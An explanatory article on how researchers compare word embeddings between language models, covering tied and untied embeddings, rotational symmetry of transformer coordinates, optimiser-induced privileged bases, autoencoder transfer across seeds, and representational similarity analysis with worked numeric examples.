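# Comparing word embeddings across language models: raw vectors and similarity structure

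## Word vectors and the problem of comparing two models

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word inside a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Each model learns its own lists from text, and words with related meanings tend to have similar lists. The lists of two separately trained models do not correspond number by number, so researchers need an indirect way to tell whether the models represent words alike. They usually look at which words lie close together in each model and check whether the two patterns match.

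### From text to vectors

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Given "So long and thanks for", the model in their illustration assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. More precisely, models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens roughly match words, often with a space attached, and a capital letter can make a different token. Other languages break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin show a German title by Einstein in which 12 words become 27 tokens. Comparing two models token by token requires tokens that both of them have, so *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compares models within families, such as GPT-2 or Llama 3, whose members all split text into tokens in the same way.

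Every token in a model's vocabulary has a number that identifies its row in a large table, the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and is called the token embedding. An earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), gives the example of the phrase "Thanks for all the". Its four tokens become the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, and the model retrieves those four rows. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and rows of 16,384 numbers, so its embedding matrix alone contains about 2.1 billion numbers. These numbers start out random and training adjusts them, but the individual positions in a vector have no clear interpretation.

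A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs. "Bank" has one row, whether the text concerns rivers or money. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (126 in Llama 3.1 405B), and each layer adds some information from earlier positions to the vector at every position. The vector at a given position and layer is a hidden state, and it depends on context. In "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank", the hidden states for "bank" can reflect the pond. In the usual left-to-right design, later words have no effect on a hidden state. Jurafsky and Martin also give a pair of sentences in which a chicken didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". The hidden states for "it" are identical in the two sentences, because the word that shows what "it" refers to comes later.

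After the last layer, the model uses the unembedding matrix to turn the final hidden state into a prediction of the next token. This matrix holds another vector for every token. Each token's score is the dot product of the hidden state and that token's unembedding vector, calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. For example, the dot product of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 12 + 12 = 24. A final step converts the scores into probabilities.

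### One vector per token, or two

The embedding and unembedding matrices both hold one vector per token, so a designer can use a single matrix for both jobs. Press and Wolf (2016) argued for this design, called tied embeddings, in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*. They expected similar words to have similar rows in either matrix, because the network should respond similarly to synonyms in the input and give similar scores to interchangeable words in the output. In the larger of their two main test networks, tying cut the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from 66 million to 51 million. It also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 78.4 to 74.3 on test text.

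Those networks were small by present standards, and designers of large models mostly leave the input and output embeddings untied. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) note in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that Qwen3 models have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untied embeddings from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as untied. Tying saves a smaller share of parameters as models grow. The two matrices account for 73.4% of all parameters in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million, but only 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

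An untied model has two fixed vectors for "dog", an embedding and an unembedding, and they need not resemble each other. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's embedding with its unembedding in several untied models and found the two largely perpendicular. A tied model has only one vector per token, and Lopardo and colleagues found that these vectors resemble the unembeddings of a comparable untied model more than its embeddings. They trace this to early training. In a tied model with about a billion parameters, roughly 70% of the training signal that reached the shared matrix in the first thousand steps came from the output side. Comparing the "embeddings" of a tied and an untied model is therefore largely a comparison of an output vector with an input vector. A low score might reflect that mismatch and have little to do with how the two models represent meaning. *Double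 Trouble* (2026), a study of models trained on two languages, compares token embeddings only with token embeddings and hidden states only with hidden states.

### Measuring similarity

Suppose each vector in a toy model has two numbers, with "dog" at (3, 4), "cat" at (4, 3) and "car" at (4, −3). The dot product of "dog" and "cat" is 12 + 12 = 24, and that of "dog" and "car" is 12 − 12 = 0. But the dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths. If "cat" were (8, 6), which points in the same direction but is twice as long, its dot product with "dog" would double to 48.

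The remedy is to divide by the lengths. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so "dog" has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and so do the other two. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of "dog" and "cat" is 24 / 25 = 0.96, and doubling the "cat" vector doesn't change it. The similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors such as "dog" and "car", and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

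Word vectors built from real text often give sensible similarities. Jurafsky and Martin build simple vectors by counting how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a word in Wikipedia. The cosine between "information" and "digital" is 0.996, while the cosine between "information" and "cherry" is 0.018. Learned token embeddings show a similar but less tidy pattern. Lee and colleagues find that the nearest neighbours of "police" in a medium-sized GPT-2 model include "Police", "cops", "Officers" and "NYPD".

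Cosine similarity compares two vectors. To compare two lists of similarities, researchers often use the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the lists rise and fall together. It is the cosine of the two lists after subtracting each list's average from its entries, and it also runs from −1 to 1. At least three pairs of numbers are needed for a useful comparison, because the correlation between two lists of two numbers is always 1 or −1, or undefined if either list is constant. For example, 0.8 and 0.4 correlate perfectly with 0.5 and 0.4 because both lists fall. Suppose the cosines of "dog" with "cat", "wolf" and "jellyfish" are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.0 in one model and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in another. Subtracting the averages gives 0.4, 0, −0.4 and 0.1, 0, −0.1. The correlation is exactly 1, although the second model's cosines cover a much narrower range. If the second model instead had "wolf"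 at 0.5 and "cat" at 0.4, the correlation would drop to 0.5. Pearson correlation therefore depends on the pattern of the similarities and ignores their overall level and spread.

### In what sense can two vectors for "dog" agree?

In a second toy model, "dog" is (−4, 3), "cat" is (−3, 4) and "car" is (3, 4). These are the first model's vectors rotated by a quarter turn. The cosine between the two models' vectors for "dog" is 0, and the second model's vector for "car" is the same as the first model's vector for "dog". But the cosines within each model are the same, at 0.96 for "dog" and "cat", 0 for "dog" and "car", and 0.28 for "cat" and "car". The two models therefore disagree about "dog" if we compare their raw vectors, but agree if we compare how similar "dog" is to the other words in each model.

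*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which sets of vectors can agree. They can have similar geometry, meaning similar distances and neighbourhoods, even when they lie in different spaces. They can also have shared coordinates, a stronger condition that requires the same information to lie along the same directions of a common space. To test for shared coordinates, one fits a simple formula that reads some property off one set of vectors, then applies it to the other set without refitting. The paper ran this test on two languages within a model, not on two models. In one setting, the languages' geometry became similar as the training data grew, but a formula fitted to one language never worked on the other. Similar geometry therefore does not guarantee shared coordinates, and more data does not always produce them.

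Some people compare models to learn whether they organise meaning alike, whatever their makers and training data. Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2024 that capable models are converging on one shared representation of the world, even when some learn from text and others from pictures, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). If they are right, similarity between models is evidence about the world as well as about the models. The claim is much disputed. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who advised three of the four, thinks they are wrong and finds the differences between models more revealing. Efros objects that one of the tests used captioned pictures from Wikipedia, where image and text contain much the same information by design.

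Others have a more practical reason to compare models: it would save a lot of work if a finding or tool from one model carried over to another. Lee and colleagues tried this with steering vectors, which are added to a running model's hidden states to make some behaviour more or less likely, such as flattering the user or refusing a request. A steering vector from a small Llama 3 model has the wrong number of dimensions for a larger one, so they used the unembeddings of 100,000 tokens to fit a map from the small model's space to the large one's, and applied it to the steering vector. In most cases, the transferred vector shifted the larger model's answers in much the same way as a steering vector made for that model. This is fairly strong evidence that the two models' geometries have something in common, since a map fitted only on token vectors would otherwise be unlikely to preserve a steering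 vector's effect on behaviour. But the models came from one family, and Lee and colleagues assume that its members were trained on heavily overlapping data.

Researchers can compare two models' word vectors in three ways. They can compare the raw vectors, by taking the cosine between the first model's "dog" and the second model's "dog". They can compare the similarity structures, as representational similarity analysis does, by measuring how close words are to each other within each model and correlating the two patterns. Or they can first fit a map from one model's space to the other's, such as the best rotation (Procrustes alignment), and then compare the mapped vectors with the other model's vectors.

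The second and third strategies are closely related. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) defines similarity structure as the table of dot products between all of a model's vectors, and points out that when two such tables are the same, some linear map carries one set of vectors exactly onto the other. Real tables are never quite the same, so the two strategies can give different answers, and some studies use both. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) relies mainly on similarity structure, then uses fitted maps to check whether its conclusions hold under a different method.

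Measurements by Lopardo and colleagues clearly show how much the choice matters. They compared the vectors of two tied models with those of two untied models, token by token. The OLMo models have nearly the same design and were trained separately on different versions of one dataset, while GPT-Neo and Pythia share a training dataset. The figures are average cosines between the two vectors for the same token.

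| Vectors compared | Raw | After the best rotation | After an unrestricted linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B: untied unembeddings and tied vectors | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo-1B: untied embeddings and tied vectors | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| Pythia-2.8B unembeddings and GPT-Neo-2.7B tied vectors | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Pythia-2.8B embeddings and GPT-Neo-2.7B tied vectors | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |

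Some of the rise from left to right comes from the method, since a map with more freedom can fit any vectors more closely. That freedom probably doesn't explain all of the jump in the middle column, because the same kind of rotation, fitted to the same number of tokens, brings the OLMo unembeddings much closer to the tied vectors than it brings the OLMo embeddings. The raw cosines in the first column are near zero in every row, and from those alone a reader would conclude that the models have nothing in common.

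## Why the coordinates of two models do not correspond

Raw cosines near zero, like those between the OLMo models, are normal for separately trained models, even when two models have learned much the same things about words. Some pairs of models have no raw cosines at all, because a cosine requires vectors with the same number of entries, and this number, called the width, varies between models. Pythia-70m has a width of 512, and the open models in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) range from 3,584 to 5,120. Two of these, Pythia-12B and OPT-13B, have the same width of 5,120, so it is possible to compute cosines between their vectors. The results still mean little, because the tenth entry in one model has no particular relation to the tenth entry in the other.

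Differences in vocabulary are easier to handle than differences in coordinates. "Dog" may be in row 3,000 of one embedding matrix and row 18,000 of another, but a researcher can match rows by the spelling of their tokens and drop the tokens that only one model has. The columns have no labels to match, and their random starting values are unrelated in two separate runs.

The coordinates of two models don't match even when the models differ only in their random seed. To study the effects of chance in training, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Copies of the same size share a design, vocabulary and dataset, and differ only in the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and the make-up of the training batches. Most copies of a given size reach similar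 accuracy, but their coordinates differ because the models have a symmetry that allows different coordinates to produce the same outputs.

### Rotating a model without changing its output

Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which means that RᵀR = I: multiplying a vector by R and then by its transpose Rᵀ gives back the original vector. Now replace every embedding e in a model by Re. The dot product of any two embeddings stays the same:

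(Ra) · (Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = aᵀb = a · b

Lengths and cosines depend only on dot products, so they stay the same too.

The weights that take these embeddings as input must be rotated in the same way to produce the same results. Suppose a model contains the weights (1, 2), whose dot product with "dog" at (3, 4) is 3 + 8 = 11. A quarter turn moves "dog" to (−4, 3), and its dot product with the old weights is −4 + 6 = 2. The same quarter turn changes the weights to (−2, 1), and the dot product is 8 + 3 = 11 again.

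Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. The loss depends only on the model's outputs, which are the same in every orientation, so it doesn't favour any one orientation. A great many are possible, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 independent angles.

A model's random starting weights determine its orientation. These weights are usually drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that such a distribution is the same along any rotated set of axes. Every orientation is therefore equally likely at the start. Under plain gradient descent, which moves the weights directly down the slope of the loss, rotating the start leads to the same final model, rotated, so every orientation is also equally likely at the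 end.

This problem predates large language models. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016) aligned word vectors from texts of different periods because the usual training methods can rotate each period's vectors arbitrarily. The rotation preserves cosines within a period, but it means that a word's vectors from different periods can't be compared directly. The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) also warns that taking cosines directly between two models' vectors usually makes no sense.

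### The same rotation inside a transformer

Those older models were little more than tables of vectors. Current language models are transformers, which have many layers and some operations that are not simple multiplications, so the argument needs more steps. The hidden states at each position are successive values of one vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the token embedding. Each block takes the stream as input and adds its output to it.

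Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that the whole stream can rotate without any effect on the model's output. The proof follows the vector through the network:

1. Multiply every embedding by R. The stream x becomes Rx.
2. Before each block, a step called RMSNorm divides the stream by its length, up to a constant. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so the result is R times the old result.
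3. Replace the block's input matrix A by ARᵀ. Since ARᵀRx = Ax, everything inside the block is the same as before.
4. Replace the block's output matrix B by RB, and any output bias b (a constant that the block adds) by Rb. The block now adds R times its old output, so the stream remains R times the old stream.
5. Replace the unembedding matrix U by URᵀ. The token scores are the same as before.

In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain, and the result generally depends on whether the gains are applied before or after a rotation. With gains of 2 and 1, (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), and a quarter turn takes that to (−4, 6). Doing the quarter turn first gives (−4, 3), which the gains then change to (−8, 3). Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix and setting them all to 1 leaves the model's output unchanged, and the proof then applies. *QuaRot* (2024)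 does this to rotate models before compressing their numbers to four bits. In a tied model, the final gains go into the unembeddings alone, so the rotated copy generally needs separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

Some models use LayerNorm instead, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing. This removes the part of the vector that lies along the direction (1, 1, ..., 1). For example, subtracting the average turns (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5), and a quarter turn then gives (−0.5, −0.5). If the quarter turn comes first, (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), and subtracting the average gives (−3.5, 3.5). Rotating before LayerNorm gives the same result as rotating after it only if the rotation maps the line along (1, 1, ..., 1) to itself. This condition is mild, since it still leaves 130,305 free angles at a width of 512.

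Rewriting the model removes even this condition. Ashkboos and colleagues subtract the average earlier, from the embeddings and from each block's output matrix, and merge the gains into the next weights. LayerNorm then reduces to RMSNorm, and any rotation is possible. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the idea to rectangular matrices, which turn a model into a wider one that computes the same function, so a model's behaviour doesn't even determine how many coordinates it has.

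The symmetry also holds in working models, where rounding errors might have broken it. Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to a trained model with 200 million parameters. Its test loss rose slightly on average, but by far less than the loss varies between models with different random starts. Ashkboos and colleagues used the symmetry to remove up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of tasks. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) build on this method for Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 models in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*.

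### Why some coordinates are special all the same

Real models have a privileged basis, meaning that their own coordinate axes differ from randomly chosen ones. In large transformers, some coordinates of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than any other, whereas a random orientation would spread any strong feature thinly over all coordinates. Elhage and colleagues found unusually large values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their model. They also measured kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur and equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution. The kurtosis of the model's hidden states was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the states at random.

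Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the extreme values. LayerNorm was a plausible cause, since both its averaging and its gains depend on the axes, but the extreme values remained when they replaced it with RMSNorm and a single shared gain. To test whether rounding errors were responsible, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. These models performed as well as the original, which counts against rounding. The extreme values disappeared from the stream, but in the model with one shared rotation they reappeared along the axes in which the blocks do their calculations. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) that most language models have used, though they did not claim to have proved this.

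Adam gives each weight its own step size, based on a running average of that weight's squared gradients. This makes the direction of its steps, relative to the gradient, depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is (3, 4). Gradient descent steps directly against it. Adam's first step divides each entry by its absolute value, so it goes in the direction (−1, −1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's first step goes in the direction (−1, 0), which is directly against the gradient.

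Caples and Neuhaus tested directly whether Adam is the cause in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with a form of gradient descent, until both versions reached the same loss. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. This contrast is hard to explain without Adam, though a result from one small model doesn't rule out other causes in large ones.

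Adam can make some coordinates special, but this does not make two models' coordinates correspond, because which ones become special depends on the random initialization. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs at initialization, then training with Adam, gives the same model with the same reordering and flips.

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. In the standard version, disabling coordinates 308 and 381 together cut accuracy on a language test from 84.5% to 58.4%. In a separately trained BERT of the same size, the coordinates with this role were 218 and 674 at every saved stage of the run.

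Matching the special coordinates would reveal little about words, because their values hardly depend on the text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the largest values in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B and coordinates 2070 and 3398 of Mixtral-8x7B. LLaMA2-7B failed completely when they set these values to zero, but performed as before when they fixed them at their averages.

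Recent models may have weaker special coordinates because some developers have switched to Muon, an optimiser that respects rotations by Singh's test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with it. But Muon updates the weight matrices of the hidden layers, so a model's embeddings can still be trained with Adam.

### What a raw cosine gives by chance

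A raw cosine between vectors from two models should be compared with the cosines that unrelated directions give. These can be modelled as the cosine between a fixed vector and a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. Rotating both vectors together does not change their cosine, so the fixed vector can be assumed to lie along the first axis. The cosine is then the first entry of the random vector. This entry is distributed symmetrically about 0, so its average is 0. The squares of all d entries add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, which must be 1/d. Because the cosine averages 0, its standard deviation is the square root of its average square, or 1/√d.

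The cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.044 at a width of 512, 0.031 at 1,024 and 0.016 at 4,096. At a width of 1,024, about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.06 and 0.06. The average raw cosines that Lopardo and colleagues found are about what one would expect if the models' orientations were unrelated.

The calculation holds even if the animal words form the same pattern in both models, as long as one pattern has a random orientation relative to the other. The vector for "dog" in one model then still points in a random direction relative to the vector for "dog" in the other. But the same rotation applies to every word, so the cosines for different words aren't independent. If all the vectors in each model share a large common component, a chance alignment of the two components would raise all the cosines together.

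### A test on separately trained models

If two models differ mainly by a rotation, fitting and undoing that rotation should make tools from one model work on the other. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers use to look for interpretable features in a model's hidden states. The encoder selects a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and the decoder adds them up to reconstruct the hidden state.

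McCann trained an autoencoder on one model and applied it to others of the same design. McCann measured the results by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average hidden state, and negative for anything worse than that guess.

The smallest models had 104,448 parameters, two layers and a width of 64. They processed strings of brackets and gave each bracket's type, the nesting depth and whether the string was valid so far. Five of these models shared the same frozen input and output weights, and another five were initialized entirely separately. The larger models were nine Pythia-70m models with different seeds, and one was the reference for the other eight. For each pair of models and each place in the network, McCann fitted one rotation to the hidden states from a single batch of text.

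| Models | Explained variance without rotation | After one fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Toy models, shared input and output weights | negative at every internal site | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Toy models, separate starts | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m, different seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

In the Pythia models, the average score without rotation was negative from the third layer on. Recovery was weakest before the first layer, where the stream still consists of token embeddings.

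This is good evidence that a rotation accounts for much of the difference, but the scores after rotation overstate how well the models match. On the toy models, the autoencoder also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same average and covariance as the real hidden states. A high score may therefore show mainly that the rotated hidden states have the right overall spread. A stricter test is whether each dictionary direction is active on the same text in both models. For Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, which is a real improvement but far from a match.

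The models are not exact rotated copies of each other either. McCann tried to align the weights of the toy models and never came close to the threshold set in advance. The Pythia copies also behave differently from one another. Van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice answers, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

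McCann also makes a stronger claim, that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. At width 512, the expected distance between a random rotation and the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, is about √(2 × 512) = 32. The average over 56 fitted rotations was 31.99. McCann also compared the angles by which the rotations turn vectors in different planes. For a random rotation, these angles spread almost evenly around the circle, and the fitted rotations did not differ significantly from random ones in a statistical test (p = 1.000).

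These tests can't establish that much, because a completely orderly matrix could pass both. For example, a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along and the last one to the front would pass, since its distance from the identity is exactly 32 and its angles are perfectly evenly spread. McCann separately ruled out a simple reordering, because the nearest one was 29.6 away from the fitted rotation, about as far as for a random matrix. But other orderly rotations could pass, and so could a rotation that matched up two or three special coordinates, since a few coordinates out of 512 barely affect the angles.

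The p-value is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it means only that the test found no evidence of a difference. The test assumes independent values, but the angles of a random rotation are more evenly spaced than that, which pushes p towards 1. The 56 rotations aren't independent either, since they come from eight pairs of models at seven sites, and every pair includes the same reference model. And where hidden states hardly vary in some direction, noise largely determines that part of the fitted rotation, so it may look random regardless of what the models have learned. Still, the results make it very unlikely that the seeds share most of their coordinates, in the same order or a different one. That is enough to advise against comparing raw vectors, even if the rotations are not uniformly random.

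One result is hard to explain if the copies differ by a random rotation. McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia copy and matched every dictionary direction with its closest counterpart in another copy, without rotating anything. The average cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. Among about 4,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest match would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree and only the encoders differ, but both work in the same space, so a random rotation should affect both. The paper does not resolve this conflict. Perhaps the dictionaries started from the same random numbers and changed little during training.

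The study is small in other ways. McCann, an independent researcher, is the sole author, and the largest models have about 71 million parameters. In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to scrutinize the randomness claim in particular, and says that a pair of open models with over 10 billion parameters for which rotation brings no improvement would refute the rotation account. Lopardo and colleagues found that a fitted rotation also brought the vectors of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters much closer together, which agrees with at least the basic finding.

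### When direct comparison is legitimate

Orientation differs randomly between models when each starts from its own random weights. Two models that share all their starting weights begin with the same orientation, and their raw vectors can be meaningfully compared as long as training hasn't turned them far apart. *Temporal Analysis of Language through Neural Language Models* (2014) used this to track changes in word meaning from 1900 to 2009 in Google's collection of digitised books. It started each year's training from the previous year's vectors, so a low raw cosine between a word's vectors in two different years could indicate a change in meaning.

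Sharing only some of the weights may not be enough to make two models' coordinates correspond. In McCann's toy models with shared input and output weights, the autoencoder transferred perfectly at the input but failed everywhere inside the model. These frozen weights fix only the directions they use, so the remaining directions can still rotate.

Among common cases, raw vectors are probably safest to compare between models fine-tuned from the same base, meaning models trained further from the same finished weights. Fine-tuning is usually short compared with the original training, so the axes have less time to rotate. McCann cites a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that autoencoders transfer between a base model and its chat version with only light fine-tuning.

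Checkpoints, the saved stages of a single training run, are comparable if they are close together and not too early. In one toy model, an autoencoder from step 30,000 had an explained variance of 0.90 to 0.95 at step 58,000, and a rotation raised this to at least 0.98. But McCann also compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run, at one layer. The score was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one, while an autoencoder scored 0.907 on its own checkpoint.

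The fitted rotation between the two Pythia checkpoints was 16.81 away from the identity, about half the distance between different seeds. This implies an average cosine of about 0.72 between each axis and its rotated version, compared with about 0 between different seeds, so the drift is smaller than the distance suggests. The two checkpoints still shared much of their orientation, but not enough for the autoencoder to work. This is a single comparison, and *Features of SAEs are universal* calls it the most doubtful part of the study.

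Drift probably slows during training. van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of successive checkpoints and measured the angles between them. The angles grew until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000 and then shrank to around 20 degrees by the end. Even late in a run, a slightly lower cosine for one word may therefore come from movement of the axes. Words whose use should not have changed can serve as a check. If their cosines have fallen just as much, the drop is not evidence of a change specific to that word.

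## Comparing the pattern of pairwise similarities

The cosines within a model don't depend on its orientation, so representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses only those.

### The procedure

1. Choose n words that both models have.
2. Take one vector per word from each model, and use the same kind of vector in both, such as the token embedding.
3. In each model, compute the cosine similarity of every pair of words. This gives a table with n rows and n columns, the similarity matrix.
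4. Write out the entries above the diagonal as a list, with the pairs in the same order for both models.
5. Correlate the two lists. The correlation is the RSA score.

The diagonal compares each word with itself, so its entries are 1 in every model. The entries below the diagonal repeat the ones above, because "cat" is as similar to "dog" as "dog" is to "cat". Without the diagonal and the repeated entries, n words give n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four words, 780 for 40 and 499,500 for 1,000.

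The correlation in step 5 can be a Pearson correlation or a rank correlation, which first replaces each cosine with its position in order from lowest to highest. Suppose three pairs of words have cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in one model and 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in another. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is the same in both models, but the Pearson correlation is 0.92 because the middle cosine is much closer to the lowest one in the second model. A rank correlation is safer when there is no reason to expect a straight-line relation between the two models' cosines. But it ignores the size of the gaps, so a difference of 0.001 between neighbouring cosines can count as much as a difference of 0.3.

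### A four-word example

Model B below is model A turned by 90 degrees.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| truck | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

Every vector has length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is their dot product. The cosine between the two vectors for "dog" is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and it is also 0 for the other three words.

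Comparing the cosines within each model gives a different result from comparing the raw vectors. The last column shows the cosines for model B with the labels for "dog" and "car" swapped.

| Pair | Model A | Model B | Model B, "dog" and "car" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| cat, car | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| cat, truck | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| dog, car | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| dog, truck | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
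| car, truck | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

All six similarities agree between A and B, so the RSA score is 1. With the swapped labels, the score drops to 0.19, because RSA requires the words to be matched correctly between models, though not the coordinates. The diagonal has to be excluded because adding its four ones to each list would raise the swapped score from 0.19 to 0.55, although the ones contain no information about either model.

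### What equal similarities imply

The proof that a rotation preserves the dot product of two words extends to a whole table of dot products. Write a model's n word vectors as the rows of a matrix X with d columns, where d is the model's width. The product XXᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of words. Rotating every word by an orthogonal matrix R replaces X with XRᵀ, and

(XRᵀ)(XRᵀ)ᵀ = XRᵀRXᵀ = XXᵀ

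The product has n rows and n columns, so models of different widths give matrices of the same size. For example, a third model could have three numbers per word, with "cat" at (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and "dog" at (2/15, 11/15, 2/3). The cosine of these vectors is 0.8, the same as in models A and B, even though the cosine between this model's "cat" and model A's is undefined.

The converse is also true: if two models have the same matrix of dot products, some rotation carries one model's vectors exactly onto the other's. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, prove the corresponding result for invertible matrices, and a similar argument works for any list of word vectors. Let the first model's vectors be x₁, ..., xₙ and the second model's y₁, ..., yₙ. If the widths differ, add zeros to the end of the shorter vectors. Now define a map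 that takes each xᵢ to yᵢ, and any weighted sum of the x's to the same weighted sum of the y's. The squared length of such a sum depends only on the weights and the dot products, so

|Σ cᵢyᵢ|² = Σ cᵢcⱼ(yᵢ · yⱼ) = Σ cᵢcⱼ(xᵢ · xⱼ) = |Σ cᵢxᵢ|²

The map therefore preserves lengths. It is also consistent, because if two different weighted sums of the x's give the same vector, their difference has length 0, so the difference between the corresponding sums of the y's also has length 0 and those sums are equal. A linear map that preserves lengths also preserves dot products, so it acts as a rotation on these vectors. The 40 words span at most 40 of the 1,024 dimensions, but the same number of dimensions is left over in each model, and any rotation between the leftover dimensions completes the map.

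The same proof applies to cosines after dividing every vector by its length. If two models have equal cosine matrices, some rotation lines up the directions of all their words, but the lengths can be anything. The cosine matrix discards length as well as orientation. Losing length can matter because, in an unembedding matrix, doubling the length of a token's vector doubles its score at every position in a text.

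The correlation in the last step discards still more information. Suppose every word in model A gets a third coordinate of 1. Each cosine c then becomes (c + 1)/2, so 0.8 becomes 0.9 and −0.6 becomes 0.2. The RSA score between the old and new versions is exactly 1, but no rotation can turn one into the other, because their cosines differ. Two models with a perfect RSA score may therefore differ by more than a rotation.

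RSA is sensitive to uneven stretching. Carrington and colleagues show that the only invertible linear transformations that preserve every cosine are rotations combined with a uniform change of scale. Doubling the second coordinate of every word in model A lowers the cosine of "cat" and "dog" from 0.80 to 0.55 and raises that of "car" and "truck" to 0.94. The RSA score between the original and stretched versions is 0.87.

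### Where the idea comes from

The idea of comparing relations between things, rather than the things themselves, comes from psychology. In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked in what sense a mental image can resemble an object. They argued that the mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a taste. They called this correspondence between two sets of relations a second-order isomorphism. In their experiment, people judged how similar the shapes of 15 US states were, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines. The two sets of judgements largely agreed.

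A dispute in philosophy brought the idea to neural networks. Paul Churchland had proposed that concepts are points in a space of neural activity, with similar concepts close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1992 that this explains similarity only within one space. To compare one person's concepts with another's, we would first have to know that the dimensions of the two spaces have the same meaning, but the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning.

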